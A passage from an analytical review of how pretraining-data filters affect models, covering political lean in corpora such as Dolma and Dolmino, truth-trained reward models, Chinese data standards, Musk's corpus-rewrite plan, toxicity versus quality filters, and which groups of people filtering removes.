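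The result for opinion suggests that a strict educational filter discards some text that would make a model more capable. The opinion register includes the tea review, which FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored at 0.52. It also includes sermons and opinion blogs, so a filter that scores the register low also removes text in which people openly take sides. Which sides lose more text depends on who writes in this register, and register labels don't record the writers' positions.

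## Political viewpoints in more and less filtered corpora

Finding out whether filtering favors a political side requires labeling the political positions in the documents. The study of school newspapers could only compare quality scores with county vote share. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) labeled documents in four pretraining corpora and two post-training datasets.

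### Counting left- and right-leaning documents

The researchers drew a random sample from each large dataset, excluding subsets devoted to code or mathematics, and dropped documents that a language identifier did not recognize as English. Two mid-sized language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labeled each document left, right or neutral. If only one model labeled a document neutral, the researchers used the other model's label. If one model labeled it left and the other right, they used Gemma's label. The neutral label covers both pages without politics and political pages with no evident leaning.

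The prompt defined "left" as a clear bias toward Democratic or progressive viewpoints and "right" as a clear bias toward Republican or conservative ones, and it listed typical vocabulary for each.

| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
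| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |
| Dolma | Olmo 2, main pretraining | 4.3% | 1.5% | 2.75 |
| Dolmino | Olmo 2, end of pretraining | 5.3% | 1.7% | 3.12 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every sample, although at least 93% of each sample is neutral. The post-training sets have the smallest share of political documents and the most uneven split between left and right. Part of this imbalance may come from what the prompt counts as left-leaning. In the example answers, common topics among the political documents have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful", so an assistant's polite objection to a stereotype could be classified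 as left-leaning.

The rows are not all comparable. The paper's first version covered Olmo 2, and a 2026 revision switched to Olmo 3 and a new classifier. The counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile are identical in both versions, so they probably come from the old classifier. If so, the gap between RefinedWeb's 2.27 and Dolma 3's 1.77 could come from the classifiers rather than the corpora. The safest comparisons are between the two Olmo 3 corpora and between the two Olmo 2 corpora.

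### What changes when the filtering gets stricter

Comparing Dolma 3 with Dolmino 3 comes close to a natural experiment on filtering. The Allen Institute uses the broader Dolma 3 for about 90% of Olmo 3's pretraining computation, then switches to the smaller, more strictly selected Dolmino 3 for the rest. If quality filtering favored one political side, Dolmino 3 should lean further toward that side than Dolma 3 does.

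The left-to-right ratio rose from 2.75 to 3.12 between the two stages in Olmo 2 and fell from 1.77 to 1.66 in Olmo 3. Both changes are small, but larger than sampling error would explain. Among documents with a political label, the left-leaning share rose by 2.4 percentage points in Olmo 2 and fell by 1.6 points in Olmo 3. The revision makes it hard to maintain as a general rule that stricter filtering moves a corpus to the left, though someone who read only the earlier version could reasonably have concluded that it does.

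Ceron and colleagues also measured positions on eight policy issues. A language model judged whether each document supported or opposed a policy, and they computed

$$S=\frac{\text{support}-\text{oppose}}{\text{support}+\text{oppose}},$$

which runs from −1, if every document with a position is against the policy, to 1, if every one is in favor. The published counts for Olmo 2's corpora give these values:

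| Policy | Dolma | Dolmino | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.65 | left |
| Liberal society (civil rights, minority protections) | 0.58 | 0.52 | right |
| Larger welfare state | 0.53 | 0.31 | right |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.31 | left |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.37 | left |
| Limits on migration | −0.17 | −0.27 | left |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.52 | −0.41 | right |
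| Restrained public spending | −0.56 | −0.40 | right |

Four issues moved left and four moved right. With all eight combined, left-leaning positions outnumber right-leaning ones by 2.63 to 1 in Dolma and 2.60 to 1 in Dolmino, so the balance barely changed by this measure.

The subject matter did change. Dolmino's sample was a third smaller than Dolma's, yet it contained 3,222 documents that took a position on environmental protection, compared with 1,889 in Dolma's. Most text on that issue leans left in both corpora, so a corpus with more of it will get more left labels even if nobody selected for a position on the issue. This resembles the effect of topic on the GPT-3 filter's scores, except that here the topic is itself associated with one political side.

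The researchers conclude that curation has only a limited effect on political content and largely preserves a corpus's broad orientation. Their main evidence is the correlation between corpora across the eight issues, which averages 0.96 for the four pretraining corpora and reaches 0.99 between Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because a correlation across issues measures only whether the policies fall in the same order, with similar spacing, in both corpora. If filtering halved every value of $S$, the correlation would still be exactly 1, though the filtered corpus would be much more balanced. The two Olmo 2 corpora correlate at about 0.95 even though support for the welfare state fell by two-fifths between them. Ceron and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They report that opposition to free-market policy is about twice as strong in RefinedWeb and the Pile,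 which they consider the least curated, as in the two Olmo 3 corpora, and conclude that curation can change the strength of a position without reversing it.

These corpora are not enough to settle either reading, because Dolmino's developers changed the mix of sources as well as removing the worse pages from Dolma. Suppose a web corpus has 200 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning pages, and a filter keeps 60 of the left-leaning pages and 50 of the right-leaning ones. The filter has favored the right. If the developers then add academic papers, 50 of them left-leaning and 5 right-leaning, the new corpus has 110 left-leaning and 55 right-leaning documents, the same 2 to 1 ratio as before filtering.

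Even the less filtered side of the comparison has already been filtered. Olmo 2's first-stage mix includes web pages that had passed DCLM's quality classifier, so despite its name it is not the rule-filtered Dolma of 2024. Dolma 3 had been through a classifier too. The comparison is therefore between strict and stricter selection, and it provides little evidence of how the first quality filter changed the raw web. Labeling samples of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, which differ by a single classifier, would show what share of left- and right-leaning pages that classifier keeps.

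There is reason to expect some difference in such a test. Left-leaning documents in these corpora more often concern renewable energy, affordable housing, gender equality and minority rights, while right-leaning ones more often concern taxes, markets, Christianity, guns and abortion law. Even without instructions about politics, an educational-value classifier might score a page on solar power higher than a sermon.

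### Could the lean be a labeling error?

When nearly all documents are neutral, even a small error rate on them can produce enough false labels to outnumber the genuinely political documents. On news articles that people had already rated, the classifier in the paper's first version labeled 14.1% of the neutral articles left and 5.5% right. This left-to-right ratio of 2.6 is almost the same as the one found in the Pile and close to those in Olmo 2's corpora. A classifier with these error rates would make a corpus appear left-leaning even if it contained no politics.

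Removing errors that split in the same proportion as the total leaves that proportion unchanged, so the coincidence is less damaging than it first appears. In 10,000 documents from the Pile, the classifier labels 446 left and 175 right. Suppose that 392 of those labels are wrong and that they split as the errors did in the news test, into 282 left and 110 right. The correct labels would then be 164 left and 65 right, which is still 2.5 to 1. For the correctly labeled documents to be evenly balanced, the same number of errors would have to include 5.5 wrong left labels for every wrong right label. Otherwise, the imbalance could be dismissed only if nearly every political label were wrong.

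Errors on web pages could be more lopsided than errors on news. The revised prompt lists "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, but "estate tax" is the ordinary legal name, which an accountant's website would use without political intent. On 145 web documents from Dolma, the revised classifier achieved F1 scores of 88% for left and 87% for right, but none of those documents was neutral, so this test doesn't measure how often neutral pages get a political label. On news, the revised classifier still assigned a side to about 14% of neutral articles. The corresponding rate on web pages must be lower, since only about 5% to 6% of the Olmo 3 corpora received a political label.

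The revised classifier found 75% of right-leaning news articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones, so Ceron and colleagues note that they may have underestimated the left-leaning share.

Their main reply is to check where the documents came from. The rated news articles come from the 94 most visited American news outlets of 2019, and the researchers called an outlet left-leaning if more of its articles were rated left than right. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% of the documents from these outlets in RefinedWeb, 84.6% in Dolma 3 and 79.9% in Dolmino 3.

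This outlet analysis depends partly on the classifier, although the researchers present it as independent, because they counted only documents that the classifier had already labeled left or right. The list of outlets also pushes the result to the left, since 74 of the 94 count as left-leaning. If every outlet had contributed the same number of documents, the left-leaning share would have been 79%, almost exactly the figure for Dolmino 3. An outlet counts as fully left-leaning even if most of its articles are neutral and only a few more lean left than right. The earlier version weighted the outlets and got much lower shares, 59.3% in Dolma and 65.3% in Dolmino. The direction of change from Dolma to Dolmino also differs between the versions.

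People rated the articles in this check, so the overall lean is less likely to be purely a product of language models' judgment. They found 1,148 left-leaning and 627 right-leaning articles, a ratio of 1.8, about the same as in Dolma 3. Much of the imbalance may therefore already exist in popular American news before anyone filters it, at least as these raters saw it.

The outlet data also suggest that stricter selection removes news as a genre, rather than conservative journalism in particular. Between Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, the share of documents from left-leaning outlets fell from 1.09% to 0.10%, and the share from right-leaning outlets fell from 0.20% to 0.02%, a drop of about nine-tenths in each case. For Olmo 2, the earlier version found that high-ranked news outlets supplied 7% of Dolma's right-leaning documents and only 1% of Dolmino's. This pattern fits the finding that a classifier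 of DCLM's type may treat news articles as low quality.

### From the corpus to the model

Ceron and colleagues then tested whether models' political positions match those in their training data. They used 239 policy statements from online questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They gave the models each statement in six wordings, each with 12 instructions, and sampled 30 answers per combination, for 2,160 answers per statement. They then averaged the answers to place each model between −1 and 1 on each of the same eight issues.

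The correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data averaged 0.88 (0.87 in the first version). It was 0.92 for Olmo 3's base model and Dolma 3, and 0.88 for Falcon2 and RefinedWeb. The confidence interval for Falcon2 is wide, from 0.46 to 0.98, because there are only eight data points. For Pythia and the Pile, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, probably because Pythia often failed to give a valid answer.

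It is tempting to read this as proof that models absorb the politics of their corpora. In some sense they must, since a base model has learned everything it knows from text. But the correlation is poor evidence that a particular corpus, or a particular filtering decision, produced a particular model's views. The corpora resemble each other too closely. RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 correlate at 0.956. If Falcon2 correlates at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, then its correlation $r$ with Dolma 3 must satisfy

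$$r\ \geq\ 0.88\times0.956-\sqrt{(1-0.88^2)(1-0.956^2)}\ \approx\ 0.70.$$

Falcon2 would match Dolma 3 fairly well even though its developers did not train it on that dataset. The researchers chose models whose training datasets mostly do not overlap, but most of those datasets draw on Common Crawl, so they may still share some pages.

The correlation also doesn't show how far a model's positions would move if the data changed. Doubling the right-leaning text in Dolma 3 might shift Olmo's answers a great deal, or post-training might cancel the shift. Ceron and colleagues call their results associative rather than causal, and recommend experiments that modify the data. Olmo 3's positions kept the same direction from the base model through every stage of post-training, so post-training probably didn't create them. However, the post-training data leaned the same way, so it was unlikely to reverse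 them.

### Training on truth and getting politics

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by selecting for something less contestable than quality, such as truth. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tests how training a model to favor true statements affects its political preferences.

The researchers trained reward models to score correct statements above incorrect ones. They used four sets of training data: science questions, claims about subjects in Wikipedia, questions designed to attract common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each set, five times each. Then they had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. One pair, for example,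 contrasts a call for police reform to address racism with a call to give the police more support and power.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was that the truth datasets contained political content. They found such content in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, but the lean remained when they removed it before training. The second was that the lean came from writing style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for example, a model could learn to penalize negation and appear to have a political preference. In that case, a simple model that uses only sequences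 of up to three words should show the same lean. It did for the facts written by language models, but for the other three datasets its results had no clear relation to those of the full models.

The most obvious of the remaining explanations is that left-leaning statements are more often consistent with the facts. The results by topic give this some support. The preference for the left was strong on climate and energy, where scientific findings bear on the dispute. But it was also strong on labor unions, and it reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Most of the political statements are about what a government should do, which facts about chemistry or geography don't settle.

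The lean may also have been in the base model already. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, which by Ceron and colleagues' count has two and a half times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. A model that has learned to reward plausible statements may reward familiar ones. The lean could also come from the political statements themselves, because GPT-3.5 wrote them. It may have phrased the left-leaning ones more smoothly or in more general terms, which a count of short word sequences would miss.

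Training the same Pythia models on the same statements with the true and false labels shuffled would separate some of these explanations. If the lean persisted, truth would not be its cause. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether training for truth produces more political bias than training for any other goal. Until someone runs that comparison, the result shows that a training signal with almost no explicit politics can come with a political lean, but not that truth is the cause.

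### Chinese rules on training data

Some governments and companies deliberately make viewpoint part of how they define good data. China's rules are the most detailed example. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbids content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or harm to the nation's image. Article 7 calls for providers to improve the quality of training data and its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity".

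The 2023 text keeps data quality and political values in separate articles, and its provision on data quality mentions no political position. Later standards combine them. In a 2024 draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, the State Administration for Market Regulation asked developers to check pretraining data for 29 categories of risky content, including violations of socialist core values, and to adequately filter out what they found.

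A broader national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It sets out a procedure:

1. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source.
2. After collection, the developer checks a sample again and discards the source if it exceeds the same limit.
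3. The developer filters all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers or manual checks.
4. In an assessment, people inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. An automated check covers at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

The categories of unacceptable content include political ones, such as separatism and damage to the national image, as well as obscenity, discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright infringement. The 5% limit works like C4's blocklist, but it removes whole sources rather than single pages. If 6% of a news site's articles criticize the Communist Party in ways that fall under the standard, a developer who follows it also excludes the other 94%, including articles unrelated to politics.

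The standard also includes the political test in its definition of quality. Developers are to treat safety as one of the main indicators of the quality of a model's output, and the standard's categories of unsafe output include the political ones. Its accuracy criterion calls for output that conforms to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception", which ties correctness partly to prevailing opinion.

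Yet the same document treats capability and values as separate tasks in data labeling. "Functional" annotation teaches a model to complete tasks, and "safety" annotation teaches it to give acceptable answers. Developers must write separate rules for each, and the standard recommends storing the safety data in isolation. Officials who want a model to be both useful and politically compliant seem to think developers can pursue the two goals with different data.

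It is uncertain how closely companies follow the standard. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* notes that it is a "recommended standard" and not legally binding, although the standard's introduction says that it supports the registration and testing of AI services. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, questions how closely companies will follow such guidelines while rushing to develop new models.

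### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, proposed rewriting training data instead of filtering it. In June 2025 he said xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", then retrain the model on the result (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*). He wrote that any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage" (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*).

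Musk's other posts make the plan's political purpose clear, although the words "garbage" and "errors" describe data quality and the plan resembles, on the surface, the systems that clean up web pages for pretraining. Business Today's *Too much garbage* (2025) reports that he asked users to contribute "divisive facts" for training, meaning claims that are politically incorrect but in his view true. He had also complained that Grok was parroting legacy media.

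Rewriting gives a developer more control over viewpoint than filtering does, because it can change the position each document takes and not just the proportions of documents in the corpus. But if Grok had absorbed the views of legacy media from its training data, it would apply those views when deciding which statements are errors, which makes Musk's plan partly circular. Fulay and colleagues' result suggests another difficulty, since their reward models learned to prefer true statements and leaned left. To get a different lean, xAI would have to tell the rewriting model which contested claims to accept, and the lean would then come from those instructions.

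The nearest public product to a rewritten corpus so far is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in late 2025. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) describes it as a copy of Wikipedia with material added by Grok. Updates stopped in April 2026, but Monakhova's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* reports that they later resumed, with Grok reviewing the pages on Barack Obama and Musk. Grokipedia's existence doesn't establish that xAI has trained Grok on a rewritten corpus. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Musk told employees of SpaceX, his rocket company, that Grok would learn from internal company data, including their work, and called them the AI's "parents".

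## Quality filters compared with filters for harmful content

Besides quality filters, developers often run filters that remove hate speech, threats, obscenity and pornography from their training data. If both kinds of filter removed the same documents, a developer who only wanted a more capable model would also be deciding how much toxic language it learns from. If they remove different documents, these are separate decisions.

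Some developers' reports don't clearly separate quality filters from filters for harmful content. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of training data. One is quality filtering, as in GPT-3. Others include word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of blocked websites and human reviewers. Recent reports give few details. The review found no mention of a method for ten of the models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Google's report on Gemma mentions only rules and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content".

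### Seven filters on the same sentences

To compare the approaches, Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from a 2024 Common Crawl archive. They looked for sentences naming a person listed in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and found about 128,000 such mentions per sample. They then ran seven filters on this text:

- two word lists, C4's blocklist and a list of hate terms from a database called HateBase
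- three toxicity classifiers: Perspective API (a Google service for scoring online comments), profanity-check, and the classifier used for Dolma
- two quality classifiers of the GPT-3 type, one with Wikipedia as its reference corpus and one with pages linked from Reddit

The Reddit-based quality classifier removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69.3% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. The Wikipedia classifier removed 15% of all sentences and kept 90.5% of the flagged ones, according to the paper's table (its text gives 93.5%). With either classifier, a flagged sentence was only about two-thirds as likely to be removed as an average one. The Reddit-based filter therefore increased the flagged share of the remaining text by about a quarter.

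The harm filters also disagree with one another. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. That is still roughly a hundred times the overlap expected by chance, because profanity-check flags about 0.3% of mentions overall. The toxicity classifiers therefore have something in common that the quality classifiers lack.

However, a flag from a harm filter is a poor guide to whether a sentence is harmful. A follow-up paper, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reports a test in which two linguistics students judged 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that harm filters had flagged. One sentence that Dolma's classifier flagged describes how to examine a wart. The share they kept would probably be lower in a random sample, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences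 on which automated systems disagreed. Still, some of the flagged sentences that passed quality filters probably belonged in the training data.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by separating pages that promote something harmful ("toxic") from pages that discuss it neutrally ("topical"), such as a guide to suicide prevention. They had GPT-4o label a million pages from each of three corpora.

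| Corpus | Toxic | Topical |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

FineWeb's rules discard much of the web, yet the share of toxic pages is almost the same as in the raw crawl. The mix of toxic content changed, with sexual content falling from 2.2% of pages to 0.9% and content that encourages self-harm, extreme dieting or drug abuse rising from 0.9% to 1.6%. Mendu and colleagues attribute the rise in topical pages to C4 and FineWeb having fewer shopping sites and more news, health and law.

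These percentages are approximate. On a hand-labeled test set, 87% of the pages GPT-4o labeled toxic were toxic, but that set contained far more toxic pages than the web does, so the share is probably lower for web pages. The three corpora also come from different crawls, and none had been filtered with a quality classifier, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of such a filter.

### Training with one filter at a time

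In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested how each filter affects a model. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one property of the training data at a time. Their quality classifier came from Google's PaLM model and favors text that resembles Wikipedia and books. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, which scores each document from 0 to 1.

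Before training, they compared quality and toxicity scores across C4 and the Pile and found that the two were not well aligned. Documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low ones. Books, for example, are professionally edited but can contain swearing and sex. Toxic documents were also much longer than others, and longer documents tend to score higher on quality, so length may explain part of the pattern.

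The next table shows the main results for C4, as percentage changes from a model trained on unfiltered C4. The quality classifier's worst score is 1, so a lower threshold means stricter filtering for both classifiers. Question answering is an average over many datasets. Detection is how well a model recognizes toxic text after further training on the task. Toxic output is how often the model continues a prompt with text that Perspective API scores at 0.5 or more.

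| Documents removed | Text kept | Question answering | Toxicity detection | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality, above 0.975 | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Low quality, above 0.95 | 84% | +1.0 | +1.1 | +10.4 |
| Low quality, above 0.9 | 73% | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| Low quality, above 0.7 | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |
| Toxic, above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Toxic, above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
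| Toxic, above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Toxic, above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Toxic, above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Least toxic, below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |

Quality filtering improved question answering but also made toxic output more common. Toxicity filtering made toxic output much rarer, but it also made the model somewhat worse at answering questions and recognizing toxicity.

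The effect of toxicity filtering on output is convincing because it grows steadily as the filter gets stricter. The increase in toxic output from quality filtering is less certain. The paper lists two sets of measurements for unfiltered C4, one alongside each type of filter, and the two sets differ on two of the three tests of toxic output. The gap is small on one test (84.1% against 84.6%) but proportionally much larger on the other (3.4% against 3.9%). With the higher figures as the baseline, the increase shrinks from 7–11% to about 3–6%. Removing the highest-quality documents also made toxic output more common, which would be hard to explain if quality itself were the cause. Each figure comes from a single model.

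Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity filtering may have hurt question answering simply because it left less text. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so a smaller corpus meant less variety. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that kept 73% of the text improved the results and a toxicity filter that kept 76% made them worse. But the researchers didn't train a model on a corpus with documents removed at random for comparison.

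*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) included a similar control, although with very small models. It reports that deleting every toxic sentence, 3.4% of the corpus, substantially reduced social bias and slightly hurt performance. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance by the same amount but reduced bias less. In that experiment, the loss of capability came from having less text and part of the reduction in bias came from removing toxicity, as one would expect if data quality and data values were separable.

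In later work, Nait Saada and colleagues attribute the gains from quality classifiers to removing bad text rather than to imitating the reference corpus. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that training on unfiltered text eventually gives better results when a developer has enough computing power.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues recommended that developers focus more on a model's ability to recognize toxic text than on its toxic output, because later training can reduce the output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, testing whether toxic pretraining data can make the final model less toxic.

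Their proposed mechanism concerns how models store concepts. A model can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal signals. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept $i$ as

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity has nearly the same direction as some harmless concept, suppressing one damages the other. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen few toxic examples is likely to have this problem, and that more examples would give toxicity a more distinct direction.

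They first checked this in a toy model with 4 dimensions and 12 patterns to learn. As they added data for the rarest patterns, the entanglement of those patterns fell to about the level of the others.

They then trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, which raised the total from 20 to 26 billion tokens. They trained the model twice on each mix.

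The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and data with 10% 4chan text, after several treatments meant to reduce toxicity. Steering shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean less toxic output. ToxiGen has prompts about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts has unfinished texts chosen to draw out toxic continuations.

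| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

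The model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained on none before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. With steering, the benefit was largest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, and it shrank at higher percentages.

The results for strong steering look better than they are, because steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. It raised perplexity by 84% in the 4chan model and by 32% in the clean one. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean model, so comparing those two is fairer. The 4chan model was then still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). DPO gives stronger evidence for the idea, since it reduced toxicity far more in the 4chan model and left both models about equally good at predicting text.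 It is also closer to ordinary post-training.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. The researchers measured how accurately simple classifiers could detect toxicity from Olmo-1B's internal signals. Adding 25% 4chan text improved average accuracy by about one percentage point. This suggests that the model represents toxicity slightly more clearly, but it doesn't directly measure how much toxicity overlaps with other concepts.

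Capability hardly changed. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks stayed at 51–52% for every mix, and MMLU scores ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%. Random guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so these models had little knowledge to lose, and the result may not hold for stronger ones. The best share of toxic text may also depend on model size. A larger model has more dimensions and reads far more text, so it might form a clear concept of toxicity from a much smaller share. Mendu and colleagues counted only about 4% of an unfiltered crawl as toxic, even under a broader definition. Li and colleagues say developers should find the right proportion by experiment.

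Besides toxicity, the 4chan posts added informal language and a distinctive set of political views, because they came from the site's "politically incorrect" board. Training another model with the same amount of inoffensive forum text instead would show how much of the benefit came from toxicity. Li and colleagues did not train such a model or measure the models' political positions.

The result may not extend to other kinds of harmful text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) finds that removing dangerous biological knowledge from training data gives lasting protection, and contrasts this with the poor record of filtering out toxic text.

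### Which people the filters remove

The small overlap between the filters favors treating quality and toxicity as two axes. But each filter also changes which people a corpus mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier divided the people named in their samples into four groups by gender and origin. The post-colonial groups include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

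| Filter | Western women | Post-colonial women | Western men | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 4.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| HateBase list | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.52% | 0.21% | 0.22% |
| Wikipedia quality classifier | 12.7% | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.2% |
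| Reddit-based quality classifier | 33.1% | 33.4% | 44.6% | 42.6% |

With every word list and toxicity classifier, one of the two groups of women lost the largest share of its mentions. The difference is only about four mentions per sample with Perspective API, but it is substantial with C4's blocklist and the other two classifiers. Sexual content probably accounts for much of the difference. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common occupations for Western women before filtering. The HateBase list has a different problem, since one of its most frequent matches was the phrase "married to".

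Both quality classifiers removed more mentions of men than of women. Stranisci and Hardmeier warn against reading this as a side effect of removing harmful text, since these classifiers leave most of that text in place. Subject matter is a possible cause. Acting and singing were among the most common occupations of the women in the samples, and entertainment pages may resemble the reference corpora more than pages about the men do. The study did not control for topic, so its results can't confirm or rule this out.

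Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasize the harm to women, but quality filters change the balance more because they remove much more text. In the figures above, women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering, 21.2% after C4's blocklist and 24.7% after the Reddit-based quality classifier. These figures count mentions of well-known people on web pages, so they don't measure how many women wrote the pages.

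In their follow-up, Stranisci and colleagues found that C4's blocklist flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates are high because every sentence in the comparison had already triggered at least one of four harm filters. They show what share of the flagged sentences this list caught, not how often filtering would remove a mention of a transgender person from a corpus.

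The follow-up also tested three guardrails, models that screen what goes into and comes out of a finished assistant. All three flagged a sentence that none of the four data filters had flagged, which accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners for its voter drive. The students wanted to keep 54 sentences because they expressed political viewpoints. A developer who used a guardrail to clean training data could therefore remove political positions along with toxic language. The audit did not count left- and right-leaning sentences separately, so it can't show whether one side would lose more.

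## Whether capability gains require the exclusions

Most of the filters described so far exclude some people's text more than others'. Whether developers have to accept this depends on why filtering makes models better. They could restore the excluded people's text and keep the gains if filtering helps only by removing junk, but not if it helps by narrowing the data to the kinds of text that raise benchmark scores. Researchers can test which explanation is right by training models on more and less filtered text.

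### What a classifier filter takes out

Nait Saada and colleagues favor the junk explanation over the common assumption that a classifier filter works because the surviving pages resemble the reference corpus. If that assumption were right, a model trained on those pages should predict the reference corpus better as the filter gets stricter. The researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on selections of varying strictness, using several reference corpora. For all but one of these corpora, predictions first improved and then got worse as the filter got stricter, while accuracy on school science questions mostly kept rising. For two of them, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference corpus worse than models trained on unfiltered text.

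So resemblance isn't the reason, but the filter may also remove good text. Nait Saada and colleagues also split a reference corpus into tenths by quality score. As the filter got stricter, models predicted the top tenth better and the bottom tenth much worse. The filter had narrowed what the models were good at, even within text that developers had chosen as good. The researchers think the low-scoring tenths are probably worse text, since those tenths resemble the raw crawl, but they could also be good text in an ordinary style.

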